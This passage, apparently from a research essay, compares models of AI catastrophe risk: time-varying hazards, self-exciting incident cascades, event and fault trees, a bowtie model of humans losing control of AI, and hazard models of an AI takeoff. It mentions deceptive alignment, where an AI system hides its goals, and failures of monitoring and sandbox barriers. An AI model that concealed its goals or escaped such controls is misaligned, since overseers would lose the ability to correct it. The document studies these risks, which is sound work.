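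The timing of attacks can therefore matter as much as their frequency, and an estimate of the number of attacks per century leaves much of the risk undetermined if it omits when they occur. If attacks arrive at a rate of 0.03 a year for the first 25 years and their effects seldom overlap, attacks in the last five of those years account for 52 percent of the expected extra hazard, while attacks in the first ten account for only 10 percent. Preventing every attack between years 20 and 25 would thus reduce the extra hazard slightly more than halving the number of attacks over all 25 years would. If the attack rate also doubled every five years, because the same advances help attackers, the share from years 20 to 25 would rise to 75 percent.

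All of this assumes that an attack *multiplies* the hazard. If an attack instead added a fixed 0.01 a year for five years, it would add 0.05 in total, whenever it happened. The better assumption depends on the mechanism. If companies respond to an attack by skipping safety tests, they let through a larger share of dangerous systems. This does more harm once the systems are more dangerous, so a multiplier seems right. Thieves who release copies of one present-day model add a risk that need not grow as newer models improve.

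A sudden end after five years is also artificial. Suppose instead that the world recovers at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, as in the earlier two-state example, while the takeover hazard keeps doubling every five years, a growth rate of 0.139 a year. Averaged over worlds that have recovered and worlds that have not, the extra hazard from an attack grows at about 0.139 − 0.1, or nearly 4 percent a year, even though the attack's effects are wearing off. The extra hazard shrinks from the start only if the average recovery takes less than 7.2 years. With ten-year recovery and a 30-year horizon, an attack adds the most risk if it happens between years 21 and 22. Earlier attacks have much of their effect while the takeover hazard is still low, and later ones have less time to add risk before the 30 years end.

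The date is a proxy for capability, and a trigger event can make it a poor one. Suppose an attack in year 20 frightens governments into halting AI development for five years and has no other effect. In a model based on dates, the takeover hazard would keep doubling throughout the pause. If the hazard depends on capability, it stays at 0.016 until the pause ends, then resumes its old path five years late, which lowers the 30-year chance of takeover from 36.5 to 26.2 percent. This may understate the benefit during the pause. Gan's paper on risk ceilings separates the danger of running existing systems, which builds up every month, from the danger of training stronger ones, which a pause removes.

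### Hazards that depend on how long a crisis has lasted

If a crisis has a constant recovery rate r, the chance that it lasts at least u more years is exp(−ru), however long it has already lasted. This memorylessness fails in well-studied cases. *A General Framework for Joint Multi-State Models* (2025) reports that the time people spend in a sleep stage often does not follow this exponential pattern, and that the risk of disease progression in AIDS can depend on the time since infection.

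The five-year tripling in the previous example breaks the assumption. Someone who knows that the hazard is currently tripled also needs the date of the attack to tell whether the tripling will last five more years or five more days.

A *semi-Markov* model lets each rate vary with the time since the subject entered its present state, so the clock restarts at every change of state. Xu and Mansmann study leukaemia patients, whose hazard of death often surges immediately after a stem-cell transplant and then declines. A model that counts only the time since diagnosis has difficulty capturing this surge, because it comes at a different time for each patient. In their analysis, models with a single clock can give systematically biased estimates when an event restarts the clock.

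*pammtools* (2018), which describes a statistical software package, gives a rule for choosing between clocks. Restarting the clock suits rates that depend on time in the current state, such as recovery after surgery, and a continuous clock suits rates that depend on age or on the total length of a disease. By that rule, a model of AI catastrophe needs both, because capability depends on calendar time and recovery from an attack depends on time since the attack. Xu and Mansmann include a combined form, in which the hazard of death after a disease progresses is a function of the time since progression, multiplied by a factor that depends on when the progression happened. A modeller could use the same form to make an attack in year 20 more dangerous than one in year 5 while letting the effects of both fade.

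There is also a way to add memory while keeping every rate constant, which is to split one state into several. Jackson calls these hidden stages *phases*. In the earlier example, an attack raised the takeover hazard by 0.012 a year for ten years on average. Replace that single elevated state with two:

- An acute stage lasts two years on average and adds 0.03 a year to the hazard. After it, 60 percent of worlds recover.
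- The other 40 percent enter a chronic stage, which lasts 20 years on average and adds 0.0075 a year.

The average crisis still lasts ten years (2 + 0.4 × 20) and, if no catastrophe cuts it short, still adds 0.12 to the cumulative hazard, half of it in each stage. But the expected time remaining now rises with the age of the crisis, from ten years at the start to almost 20 after ten years, because a crisis that has lasted that long is almost certainly chronic. About 10 percent of crises last more than 30 years, twice the share in the single-state model. The danger also comes sooner. In the first two years an attack adds 0.040 to the cumulative hazard, compared with 0.022 in the single-state model, so a government that took two years to respond would be too late to prevent a third of the added hazard instead of under a fifth.

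Enough phases can in theory reproduce any pattern of durations, but each one adds parameters. The model with a single elevated state needed two, a recovery rate and an extra hazard. The two-stage version needs five: an extra hazard and a recovery rate for each stage, and a rate of passing from acute to chronic. Jackson, who maintains a widely used program for multi-state models, says that in his experience users commonly fit models with more parameters than their data can support, which typically makes the fitting procedure fail. He also finds the rates of movement between phases hard to interpret.

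He fixes this by tying the phase rates together so that they imitate a standard curve with two parameters, a scale and a *shape*. A shape above one means that a crisis becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts, and a shape below one mostly means the reverse. This needs one more parameter than a constant recovery rate. For shapes of about 0.7 and below, the chance of leaving the crisis falls at first but rises again at long durations, where the standard curves keep falling, which is a drawback for anyone worried about very long crises.

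The extra parameters improve accuracy more for some questions than for others. *Gone with the Record* (2022) compares a memoryless model with a semi-Markov one in a simulation of devices that have degraded but not yet failed. The memoryless model is fairly accurate for devices near the average time since degradation, but inaccurate for those that degraded recently or long ago. The semi-Markov model captures the difference between recent and older degradation, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample. Adding a phase is a compromise between the two. In a test on simulated illness data in *Assessing treatment efficacy for interval-censored endpoints using multistate semi-Markov models* (2025), the memoryless model predicted that illness would become common earlier than it did, a semi-Markov model matched the data closely, and a model with phases fell between them.

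### Events that set off further events

Neither extension lets attacks accumulate. Two attacks a month apart may do more damage to international trust than one, and an AI accident may prompt others by exposing a weakness that attackers can copy. A *self-exciting* process, or Hawkes process, represents this by letting every event temporarily raise the rate of further events. Cui, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Renewal Hawkes Processes*, trace it to a 1971 paper by the statistician Alan Hawkes. The rate at time t, which statisticians call the intensity, is

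λ(t) = μ + η × [g(t − t1) + g(t − t2) + …],

where t1, t2 and so on are the times of all past events. The *background rate* μ is the rate at which events would arrive if none had happened before. The *decay kernel* g describes how the effect of an event fades, and the total area under it is one. The *branching ratio* η is the expected number of further events that each event triggers directly.

*Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process* (Lambe, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the formula with a background rate of 1, a branching ratio of 0.6 and an exponential kernel, g(u) = exp(−u/0.5)/0.5. With this kernel, triggered events follow after half a unit of time on average. If the unit is a year, one event raises the rate from 1 a year to 2.2. If nothing else happens, the rate falls to 1.16 after one year. If a second event comes six months after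 the first, their effects add and the rate jumps to 2.64.

The same process has a simpler description as a family tree, which Hawkes and Oakes worked out in 1974. Background events arrive at rate μ. Each has a random number of direct offspring, η on average, each of those has offspring of its own, and so on. One background event therefore leads to

1 + η + η² + η³ + … = 1/(1 − η)

events on average, counting itself. With η at 0.6 this comes to 2.5, so other events trigger 60 percent of all events. The kernel does not appear in the formula. It determines when the offspring arrive but not how many there are.

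With several types of event, a table of branching ratios replaces the single one. Take misuse incidents and alignment incidents, in which an AI system pursues goals that its operators did not intend. Suppose that each incident triggers 0.1 further incidents of its own type on average. A misuse incident also triggers 0.3 alignment incidents, perhaps because companies hurry out defensive systems with less testing, and an alignment incident triggers 0.2 misuse incidents. One background incident of each type starts the process. If M and A are the expected totals of misuse and alignment incidents, then

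M = 1 + 0.1 M + 0.2 A

A = 1 + 0.3 M + 0.1 A.

The solution is M = 1.1/0.75, or about 1.47, and A = 1.2/0.75, or 1.60. Without the cross-effects, each total would be 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

| Background incidents | Expected misuse incidents | Expected alignment incidents | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misuse | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| One alignment | 0.27 | 1.20 | 1.47 |
| One of each | 1.47 | 1.60 | 3.07 |
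| One of each, without cross-effects | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.22 |

The cross-effects increase the number of incidents by 38 percent. Alignment incidents are more common in total, but preventing a background misuse incident avoids slightly more incidents overall than preventing a background alignment incident, because misuse incidents trigger more follow-on incidents.

These totals count incidents rather than catastrophes, because a Hawkes process has no absorbing state. A modeller can add one by giving each incident a small chance of being irreversible. If that chance is 1 percent, the probability of catastrophe in the example is about 3.0 percent with cross-effects and 2.2 percent without them. Most incidents are survivable, so others can follow, and cross-effects raise the probability of catastrophe by making these later incidents more likely. They do not change the chance of a first incident,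 just as infection between bonds did not change the chance of a first default.

### When cascades stop dying out

With one type of event, the formula 1/(1 − η) grows without limit as η approaches one. When η is 0.9, a background event leads to ten events on average, including itself, and when η is 0.99, it leads to a hundred. When η is above one, each event triggers more than one other on average, and some cascades never end. For example, if η is 1.2 and the number of offspring follows the usual Poisson distribution, about 31 percent of background events start an endless cascade, and the rest start cascades that die out by chance.

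With several types of incident, the equivalent of η is the *spectral radius* of the table of branching ratios, which for such a table is its largest eigenvalue. The expected number of incidents eventually grows or shrinks by this factor from one generation to the next. *Spectral analysis of multivariate stationary Hawkes processes* (2026) gives the standard result that when this factor is below one, every cascade is finite and the process can settle at a steady average rate. In the misuse and alignment example, the factor is 0.1 + √(0.3 × 0.2), or 0.345, well below the threshold. If each type instead triggered 0.5 incidents of the other, the expected total for each would be 2.5. At 0.8 it would be 10, and at 0.9 the cascades would reach the threshold. Near the threshold, a small error in a branching ratio greatly changes the total.

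A one-way link between incident types cannot push the system past the threshold on its own, but it can make cascades larger. Suppose that a misuse incident triggered three alignment incidents instead of 0.3, while alignment incidents triggered no misuse. The spectral radius would be only 0.1, so the cascade would soon die out, but one background incident of each type would still lead to 4.8 alignment incidents.

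*Non-normal amplification in multitype Hawkes-ETAS models of earthquake triggering* (Sornette, 2026) examines the same effect in earthquakes, which it divides into three types by how the fault slips. In a scenario modelled on Japan's 2011 Tohoku earthquake, a quake of the dominant type directly triggers 1.03 others on average. The cascade still dies out, even though this average is above 1, because many of the triggered quakes belong to a type that triggers few of the dominant type in return. The spectral radius is only 0.75, and the cascade produces 4.94 further quakes on average, compared with 2.34 if the types did not trigger each other. Sornette chose these figures to illustrate the mathematics and did not estimate them from earthquake records. He argues that fitting a single branching ratio to all the quakes together would tend to overestimate how close the system was to the threshold.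 Pooling all AI incidents into one series could lead to the same mistake.

An endless cascade is also a sign that the model has left something out. AI incidents could not multiply forever, because either governments would shut down the systems involved or one incident would be irreversible. Beyond the threshold, incidents would keep multiplying until something outside the model stopped them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the threshold as a stability test for fleets of AI agents that can compromise one another, though its numbers are only illustrative.

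In the standard Hawkes process, events can only raise the rate of other events, which is a more serious limitation for this subject. The process cannot represent an accident that leads to strict regulation and so makes later accidents less likely. Earthquakes have protective effects too, since a quake can relieve the stress on a neighbouring fault, but Sornette's model sets these effects to zero. Nonlinear versions, such as the one that *Analysis of Contagion in China's Stock Market* (2025) describes, apply a further function to the combined effect of past events so that some events can lower the rate. The simple formula for expected totals then no longer applies, and modellers usually have to run simulations.

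### Choosing an extension

| Feature added | Question it suits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard that depends on the date | When would an attack do the most harm? | One growth rate for each hazard that changes |
| Recovery that depends on the length of a crisis | Do long crises tend to persist? | One shape parameter for each state |
| An extra stage of crisis | How soon after an attack must help arrive? | Three for each stage |
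| Self-exciting events of k types | How many further incidents does one set off, and do cascades end? | k background rates, k² branching ratios and at least one decay rate |

Growth in the hazard is the first thing to add to a model of the probability of an AI catastrophe. It takes one parameter, and in the example it changed the effect of an attack by a factor of eight between years 5 and 20. The second stage of crisis took three parameters and left the extra hazard from an attack at 0.12, so it is worth including mainly when the question is how fast to respond. A self-exciting model makes sense when incidents are frequent enough to count. It needs at least seven parameters for two types of incident and at least 31 for five types, most of the 31 being for effects of one type on another.

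Modellers can also combine changing hazards with events that set off further events. Lambe and colleagues let the background rate vary with the season to model infectious disease, and a steadily growing background rate would represent the spread of AI. Growth in the branching ratios would have a more drastic effect. If every branching ratio in the misuse and alignment example doubled every five years, the spectral radius would pass one in less than eight years. A model with fixed branching ratios, fitted to only the first few years, would show cascades that always died out.

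## How these models differ from static event trees

Growing branching ratios are one more thing to estimate, and most analysts of AI risk leave time out of their models. They break a disaster into steps, assign each step a probability and combine the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes most current risk models as snapshots, typically of one likely attack path against one assumed set of defences. Such models can still represent linked risks better than the word "static" suggests.

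### Event trees, fault trees and bowties

An *event tree* starts from an initiating event, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and branches wherever a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail. The probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities along the branches leading to it, each conditional on the path so far.

A *fault tree* works backwards from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. When the inputs are independent, the formula for an OR gate is the independence benchmark. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of both event trees and fault trees was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

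A *bowtie* joins the two at the top event, with a fault tree of causes on the left and an event tree of consequences on the right. A bowtie model posted in June 2026 takes as its top event humans losing control of advanced AI by 2070. It has six threats on the left, including recursive self-improvement, malicious misuse and deceptive alignment, in which an AI system conceals its real goals. Each threat has a base probability and two or three barriers that may fail. Deceptive alignment has a base probability of 20 percent. Its barriers are training the system to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment techniques that still work on stronger systems, and they fail with probabilities of 60, 50 and 45 percent. The path therefore contributes

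0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent.

The six paths add up to 12.4 percent. A simulation that draws each input from a range gives a median of 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 11.3 to 14.4.

That interval is much too narrow. Many of the inputs are guesses based on sources that don't contain those figures. For example, the 60 percent failure rate for sandboxing is based partly on role-playing games in which one person tried to persuade another to release an AI from confinement. The simulation also draws every input independently, so high draws tend to cancel low ones. Setting only the six base probabilities to the bottom of their ranges gives 8.2 percent, and setting them to the top gives 17.9 percent, both outside the interval.

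The model also assumes that the barriers fail independently. If the barriers on each path failed together as often as their failure rates allow, deceptive alignment would contribute 9 percent instead of 2.7, and the six paths would add up to about 38 percent. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between event probabilities.

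The right side of the bowtie has six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to extinction, each with its own barriers and a severity score out of ten. The model's expected severity is only 1.85. This mostly reflects the chance that control is never lost, although it is presented as a sign that mitigation would usually work once control was lost. The calculation multiplies every consequence by the 12.8 percent chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives about 14, which is off the ten-point scale because the model adds up six consequences that can occur together.

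Misuse has only one path in this diagram, and it leads directly to loss of control. The diagram cannot represent a survivable attack that weakens the barriers on the other five paths. It also has no dates, so losing control in 2030 counts the same as losing it in 2069.

### The 30-year example as a tree

The two-state example can show how much the missing dates matter. In it, survivable attacks occur at a rate of 0.03 a year, the first one permanently raises the terminal hazard from 0.003 to 0.015 a year, and the total risk over 30 years is 18.5 percent.

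The simplest tree has one branch point: whether an attack comes within the 30 years. The probability that it does is 1 − exp(−0.9), or 59.3 percent. On the branch without an attack, the calm hazard applies throughout and gives an 8.6 percent chance of catastrophe. For the branch with an attack, the obvious entry is the elevated hazard over the same 30 years, which gives 1 − exp(−0.45), or 36.2 percent. The total is

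0.593 × 0.362 + 0.407 × 0.086 = 0.250.

The tree's figure of 25.0 percent is 6.5 points too high because it treats every attack as if it came on the first day. Attacks that come within the 30 years arrive after 12.8 years on average, which leaves an average of 17.2 years at the higher hazard rather than 30.

The correct entry takes an average over the possible dates. If the attack comes in year s, the chance of surviving all 30 years is exp(−0.003s − 0.015(30 − s)). Weighting each date by the chance that the first attack falls on it gives a 25.3 percent chance of catastrophe on the attack branch, and the total becomes

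0.593 × 0.253 + 0.407 × 0.086 = 0.185.

This is exactly the multi-state result. A tree with the right entries can always match it, because any total probability can be split according to whether some event occurs.

An analyst can avoid the integral by splitting the attack branch by date. The middle rows of this table treat the world as being in the elevated state from the start of the decade or year in which the attack occurs.

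| How the tree treats the date of the attack | Chance of catastrophe on the attack branch | Total over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks on the first day | 36.2% | 25.0% |
| Separate branch for each decade | 29.5% | 21.0% |
| Separate branch for each year | 25.7% | 18.8% |
| Exact average over dates | 25.3% | 18.5% |

A static tree can therefore include dependence between routes, which here is the difference between 25.3 percent on one branch and 8.6 percent on the other. But the finished tree doesn't show that 25.3 percent is an average over early and late attacks.

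The tree also loses the order of events. The 59.3 percent includes worlds in which a catastrophe happens before the attack was due, and these account for 2.2 of the 15.0 percentage points that the attack branch contributes. A tree could instead branch on whether an attack comes before any catastrophe. An attack comes first with a probability of 57.1 percent, and a catastrophe follows within the period in 22.4 percent of those cases. The total probability of catastrophe is again 18.5 percent.

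This is a problem when experts supply the entries. An expert who is asked how likely a catastrophe is "if there is an attack" could correctly answer 36, 25 or 22 percent, depending on whether they imagine an attack today, an attack due at some point in the 30 years, or an attack that comes before any catastrophe. Asking for hazards avoids this ambiguity, although people may find hazards harder to judge.

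### Changes that require a new tree

The probabilities in an event tree apply to one fixed period. Suppose a government wants the ten-year risk but has only the 30-year total of 18.5 percent. Converting that total to a constant hazard gives 6.6 percent over ten years. The multi-state model gives 4.5 percent, because few worlds have been attacked by then. To get 4.5 percent from the tree, the analyst would have to recalculate every probability, whereas in the multi-state formula only t changes.

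Recovery changes the tree's probabilities but not its branches. If the elevated state lasts ten years on average, the probability on the attack branch falls from 25.3 to 17.4 percent, and the total falls to 13.8 percent. A reader who sees only the new probability would not learn that faster recovery would reduce the risk. To show recovery explicitly, the tree would need branches for whether the world is calm or elevated in each year, which gives 2^30 possible histories over 30 years, or more than a billion. The multi-state model needs only three states because the Markov property lets it merge all histories that have reached the same state.

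Repeated events and loops are harder still to represent in a tree. A tree has no arrows that lead back, so if misuse incidents trigger alignment incidents and alignment incidents trigger misuse, each further round needs new branches. Jackson and colleagues note the same limit in standard Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Cutting the tree off after a few rounds can work if cascades are short. In the earlier example with two types of incident, one background incident of each type led to 3.07 incidents on average, and a tree that stopped after three rounds of triggering would include 98.6 percent of them. If each incident still triggered an average of 0.1 further incidents of its own type but 0.8 of the other type, each round would be 90 percent as large as the one before, and the same tree would include only 34 percent of incidents.

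An ordinary fault tree also ignores order, because an AND gate gives the same result whichever failure happens first. Schilling (2015), in *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization and Transformation into the State Space*, measures the resulting error on a small electrical system. Power flows through path A until A fails, and a switch then sends it through path B. If the switch breaks before A fails, the system fails when A does, but if it breaks afterwards, power is already flowing through B and the system keeps running.

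A Markov model of this system gives a failure probability of 0.96 in a million over 400 hours. A static fault tree that counts both orders gives 1.36 in a million, which is 42 percent too high. A cruder static tree that treats any switch failure as a system failure gives 2 in a thousand, about 2,000 times too high.

Both of Schilling's static trees overestimate the risk of failure, which is the safer error for a component. Static trees of AI risk will not always err in that direction. One that omits the attack branch gives the independence benchmark of 8.6 percent, less than half the true total in the 30-year example.

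### Dynamic fault trees and dynamic event trees

Reliability engineers have worked on these problems for decades. A *dynamic fault tree* adds gates that depend on order. A priority-AND gate fails only if its inputs fail from left to right. With a dependency gate, one failure can cause other components to fail with a set probability. With a spare gate, a backup's failure rate can rise when it comes into use, which is close to a hazard multiplier. Software converts the tree into a Markov chain, in which each transition is one more failure and each state records what has failed so far and, where it matters, in what order.

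The conversion can introduce errors. Schilling tried two dynamic fault trees for the same electrical system. One gave a probability 8 percent too low because path A appeared in both the ordinary and the order-dependent parts of the tree. The other entered A as two separate failures and was almost exact, but he considers that method impractical for complex trees.

The greater cost is the number of states. The six threats in the bowtie model can occur in 64 combinations but in 1,957 different sequences. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) reports how large the chains become for designs of self-driving systems:

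| Basic failures in the tree | States in the Markov chain |
|---|---|
| 58 | 193 |
| 70 | 5,953 |
| 96 | 109,369 |
| 114 | 5,179,105 |

Going from 96 to 114 basic failures multiplied the number of states by 47, and building the largest chain took about 34 minutes on an ordinary computer. More failures did not always mean more states, since another design with 76 failures needed fewer than the one with 70. The software could also approximate the result by building only the most relevant part of the chain, then calculating one bound by assuming every unexplored path ended in failure and another by assuming none did. For the largest design, this got within 1 percent in 12 seconds, using 206,410 states.

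Solving the order-dependent parts separately is often even faster. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) converts only those parts into Markov chains, replaces each with a single failure that has the resulting probability, and solves the rest as a static tree. In tests on 124 dynamic fault trees, this method solved nearly all of them within a second and was several orders of magnitude faster than converting whole trees.

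Putting 25.3 percent on the attack branch of the 30-year tree uses the same method, because one number replaces a small Markov model. But the method requires the separate parts to be independent of the rest. If war, misuse and loss of control all change one another's hazards, they form one large part, which leaves little to separate. Basgöze and colleagues also leave out repairs, so their version could represent the attack and the higher hazard but not recovery.

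In a *dynamic event tree*, a simulation of the system generates the sequence of branch points, so the analyst does not fix it in advance. The simulation splits at each uncertain event, such as whether a valve opens, and each copy then continues with its own times, temperatures and pressures. *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Parhizkar, 2022) reviews tools for making these trees. One, developed over some 25 years, simulates a nuclear plant together with its operating crew, which consists of a decision maker, an action taker and a consultant. Another draws random values for the uncertain quantities and builds a new tree for each draw.

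The number of branches soon becomes unmanageable, so some of these programs drop branches that fall below a set probability. According to Parhizkar, such cut-offs make one early family of methods underestimate the chance of failure. This would be a serious flaw in a model of existential risk, where the branches that matter most may each be very unlikely.

These simulations also require knowing how the system behaves. Engineers can calculate how fast a reactor heats up after a pump stops, but there is no comparable model of how governments and AI companies would behave in the year after a major attack. A dynamic event tree of AI catastrophe could generate thousands of detailed histories, all based on guesses about that behaviour.

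### When a static tree is enough

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, considered Markov models but chose a static Bayesian network containing fragments of fault and event trees, because they were estimating risk over one year from scarce data. They write that Markov models make dynamics explicit but require large state spaces and parameters that analysts can rarely observe.

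The 30-year example supports that choice for a single year. Over one year, even the crude tree that places every attack on the first day gives 0.33 percent, compared with an exact 0.32 percent. Murray and colleagues could also redo their estimate every year. If they always started from the current state of the world, their estimates would stay close to the true risk, which is about 0.3 percent in a calm year and 1.5 percent in an elevated one. But the yearly trees could not give the risk over 30 years, because nobody knows in advance which years will be elevated. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method suits diffuse risks that depend on effects cascading over time.

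Static trees also work well when trigger events are rare. If attacks occur at a rate of 0.001 a year instead of 0.03, the crude tree gives 9.4 percent over 30 years, close to the exact figure of 9.0 percent. Static trees also suit events that can happen in only one order, such as breaking into a network before stealing files from it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends traditional risk-management techniques for linear risks, among which it includes cyberattacks and biological weapons. This advice is reasonable for the direct damage of an attack, but not if the attack sets off a political crisis that weakens safety testing for years.

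A tree is also easier to check. Schilling, who worked on safety at BMW, says fault trees are popular because their structure follows the system's, which makes them easy to read and revise. A network security specialist can review one branch without understanding the rest, but may not recognise the states in a Markov diagram of the same system.

A static event tree also needs fewer inputs. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have 45. Modelling these correlations can introduce new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of including them. Participants in their workshop doubted that the available data justified more complex models, and suggested that agreement on which interventions work best may matter more than accurate totals.

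By that standard, the crude 30-year tree does fairly well. It correctly shows that preventing survivable attacks would reduce the risk more than preventing terminal misuse, although it puts the ratio at about seven to one when the true ratio is four to one. But it cannot compare either policy with faster recovery, because the tree does not include faster recovery.

Analysts can also use trees inside a multi-state model, with one tree to estimate the hazard in the calm state and another for the elevated state. In the bowtie's path for deceptive alignment, for example, suppose an attack led companies to cut corners, making each of the three barriers a third more likely to fail. The chance of all three failing would rise by a factor of (4/3)³, giving a hazard multiplier of about 2.4 without a dramatic change in any single barrier.

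## Numerical models of existential and AI risk built on assumed inputs

The multiplier of 2.4 for deceptive alignment depends on an invented change in three barriers. Most numerical models of existential risk have the same weakness, because their results are calculated from inputs that the modeller chose or took from someone else's judgement. In most of these models, no survivable event changes the hazard of a catastrophe, and where one does, the modeller chose the size of the change.

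### One live state and eleven ways to leave it

*Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, the 2023 forum post, has a single live state and eleven absorbing states, one for each risk on Ord's list. For each risk, the author takes Ord's probability over 100 years and adds an assumption about how the hazard changes. Eight hazards are constant. The nuclear war hazard peaks around 2050 at twice its baseline, the climate change hazard doubles every ten years, and the AI hazard doubles every five. The author offers these trends only as a demonstration.

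The total after a century is 17.8 percent. The model scales each trend to reproduce Ord's probability, which fixes every cumulative hazard in advance, so any other set of trends scaled this way would also give the same total as the independence benchmark. Removing nuclear war lowers the total by 0.08 percentage points, as in the earlier calculation.

The trends affect which catastrophe comes first. Ord gives nuclear war and climate change the same probability, but in the model nuclear war is slightly more likely to come first because more of its hazard falls early in the century, when another catastrophe is less likely to have already happened.

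If the AI hazard doubles every five years, half of the century's cumulative AI hazard falls in the last five years and only about a thousandth in the first fifty. If the total risk from AI over the century is set to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next fifty years is about 1 in 10,000. Few people who accept Ord's estimate would accept that figure, which is a reason to doubt the assumed trend. The author recommends using such models to check whether estimates are reasonable.

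The model also gives an expected time of 194 years until a catastrophe. To calculate this, the author assumes that after Ord's century ends, the climate hazard is zero and the AI hazard stays constant.

Because this model has only one live state, its routes compete, and none can make another more likely. The author does not compute the proposed elevated states. A commenter suggested great-power war as one such state, and adding it would require a frequency, a duration and a multiplier.

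Ord's guess that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of total risk limits the possible combinations of these three numbers but doesn't determine any of them. If such wars begin once a century on average, their effects last ten years on average, and all hazards are otherwise constant, a war would have to multiply every hazard on the list by about 2.5 to account for a tenth of the 17.8 percent. If wars begin half as often, the multiplier has to be about 4. Both versions fit Ord's guess, but they lead to different conclusions about whether to prevent wars or shorten their aftermath.

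### Collapses that change later prospects

Sasha Cooper, who writes on the same forum under the name Arepo, starts from a collapse that people survive, an event most lists of existential risks leave out. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* sets out three models with seven states. Four describe levels of technology on one planet: a struggle for survival after a collapse, preindustrial society, industrial society, and a "time of perils" in which civilisation can badly damage itself. The other three are a civilisation on several planets, one that has reached other stars, and extinction. Cooper treats reaching other stars as roughly equivalent to permanent safety, so the chain has a good absorbing state as well as a bad one, extinction.

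In the simplest version, which Cooper calls the cyclical model, the chance of moving on from a given level of technology does not depend on the number of past collapses. A collapse does damage only because the survivors might die out before they recover. The decay model lets the probabilities change with each collapse.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the number of past collapses can matter. Suppose that each civilisation that enters the time of perils has a 50 percent chance of reaching safety, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 30 percent chance of a collapse from which it always recovers. In the cyclical model, the chance of eventually reaching safety is 0.5/(1 − 0.3), or 71 percent, both before and after a collapse. If each collapse instead cuts the next civilisation's chance of reaching safety by a fifth and adds the difference to its chance of extinction, the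 chance of eventually reaching safety is 0.5/(1 − 0.3 × 0.8), or 66 percent, before any collapse and 53 percent after the first. This 13-point drop comes entirely from the assumed cut of a fifth.

Cooper expects collapses to lower the odds mostly because of resources. Each civilisation uses up what is easiest to reach, so a later one would find less coal and oil and, after two or three collapses, might run out of phosphorus, which farmers need for fertiliser. But Cooper also allows that the first few collapses could improve the odds if survivors were more careful with dangerous technology, and the model can represent either effect.

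A third version follows progress within the time of perils year by year, so that smaller setbacks count too. In Cooper's rough example, the annual risk of a collapse is 0.2 percent and an economic depression sets progress back ten years. The depression adds about 2 percent to the chance of a collapse by keeping civilisation exposed for longer. If a collapse cuts the chance of long-term success by 20 percent, the depression reduces that chance by 0.4 percent. A setback can therefore raise total risk without changing any annual hazard, as well as by multiplying a hazard or adding to one.

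The number of past collapses is almost the only history these models include. They do not record how long ago the last collapse happened or what caused it, though Cooper thinks both could matter, since a nuclear war destroys resources that a pandemic would leave for the survivors. Cooper also says the models treat AI in little detail, partly on purpose. Counting could still be useful for modelling AI incidents, because it would allow a third serious attack to damage institutions more than the first. Cooper later built calculators from the models, in which users supply the probabilities.

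### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

The most detailed hazard models specific to AI are in four papers that Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published in November 2026. All four model a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the models, this period lasts 18 months without regulation. The only catastrophe they include is an irreversible loss of control, and Gan divides its hazard into two parts.

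The distinction between state risks and step risks goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a *state risk* as one that comes from being in a vulnerable condition, such as exposure to asteroids, and grows for as long as the condition lasts. A *step risk* comes from a single dangerous transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and waiting does not increase it.

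In Gan's version, *state hazard* comes from keeping an existing model in operation. It accrues every month, because each month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* comes from training a more capable model that might behave in unforeseen ways. It builds up with each gain in capability, whether the gain takes a month or a year. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, combines them in one equation:

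λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. The state hazard h and the step hazard k both depend on F, and dF/dt is the speed of progress. S is the stock of *safety knowledge*, which grows as researchers learn to align and test models. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards from then on.

Slowing down can therefore add risk during a stage of development but reduce it afterwards. For example, a ten-month stage with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total step hazard of 0.10 adds 0.20 to the cumulative hazard if there is no safety research. Stretching the stage to 20 months doubles the state hazard but leaves the step hazard at 0.10, for a total of 0.30. If safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, the rate Gan uses, each month of growth removes 8.3 percent of later hazard. The ten-month version then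 adds 0.134 and the 20-month version 0.143, so the slower path is still slightly more dangerous during the stage itself. But it ends with ten more months of safety knowledge, which cuts all later hazard by 58 percent.

In Gan's baseline, where development is unregulated, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The best policy he finds that leaves capability research untouched puts more than a third of computing power into safety research at the start and lowers that share to the usual 5 percent by the middle of the capability range. This policy reduces the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent, but customers receive 11.5 percent fewer AI services during the takeoff than they otherwise would have. A constant safety share that reduces services by the same amount lowers the probability only to 58 percent, because knowledge gained late protects against less of the danger.

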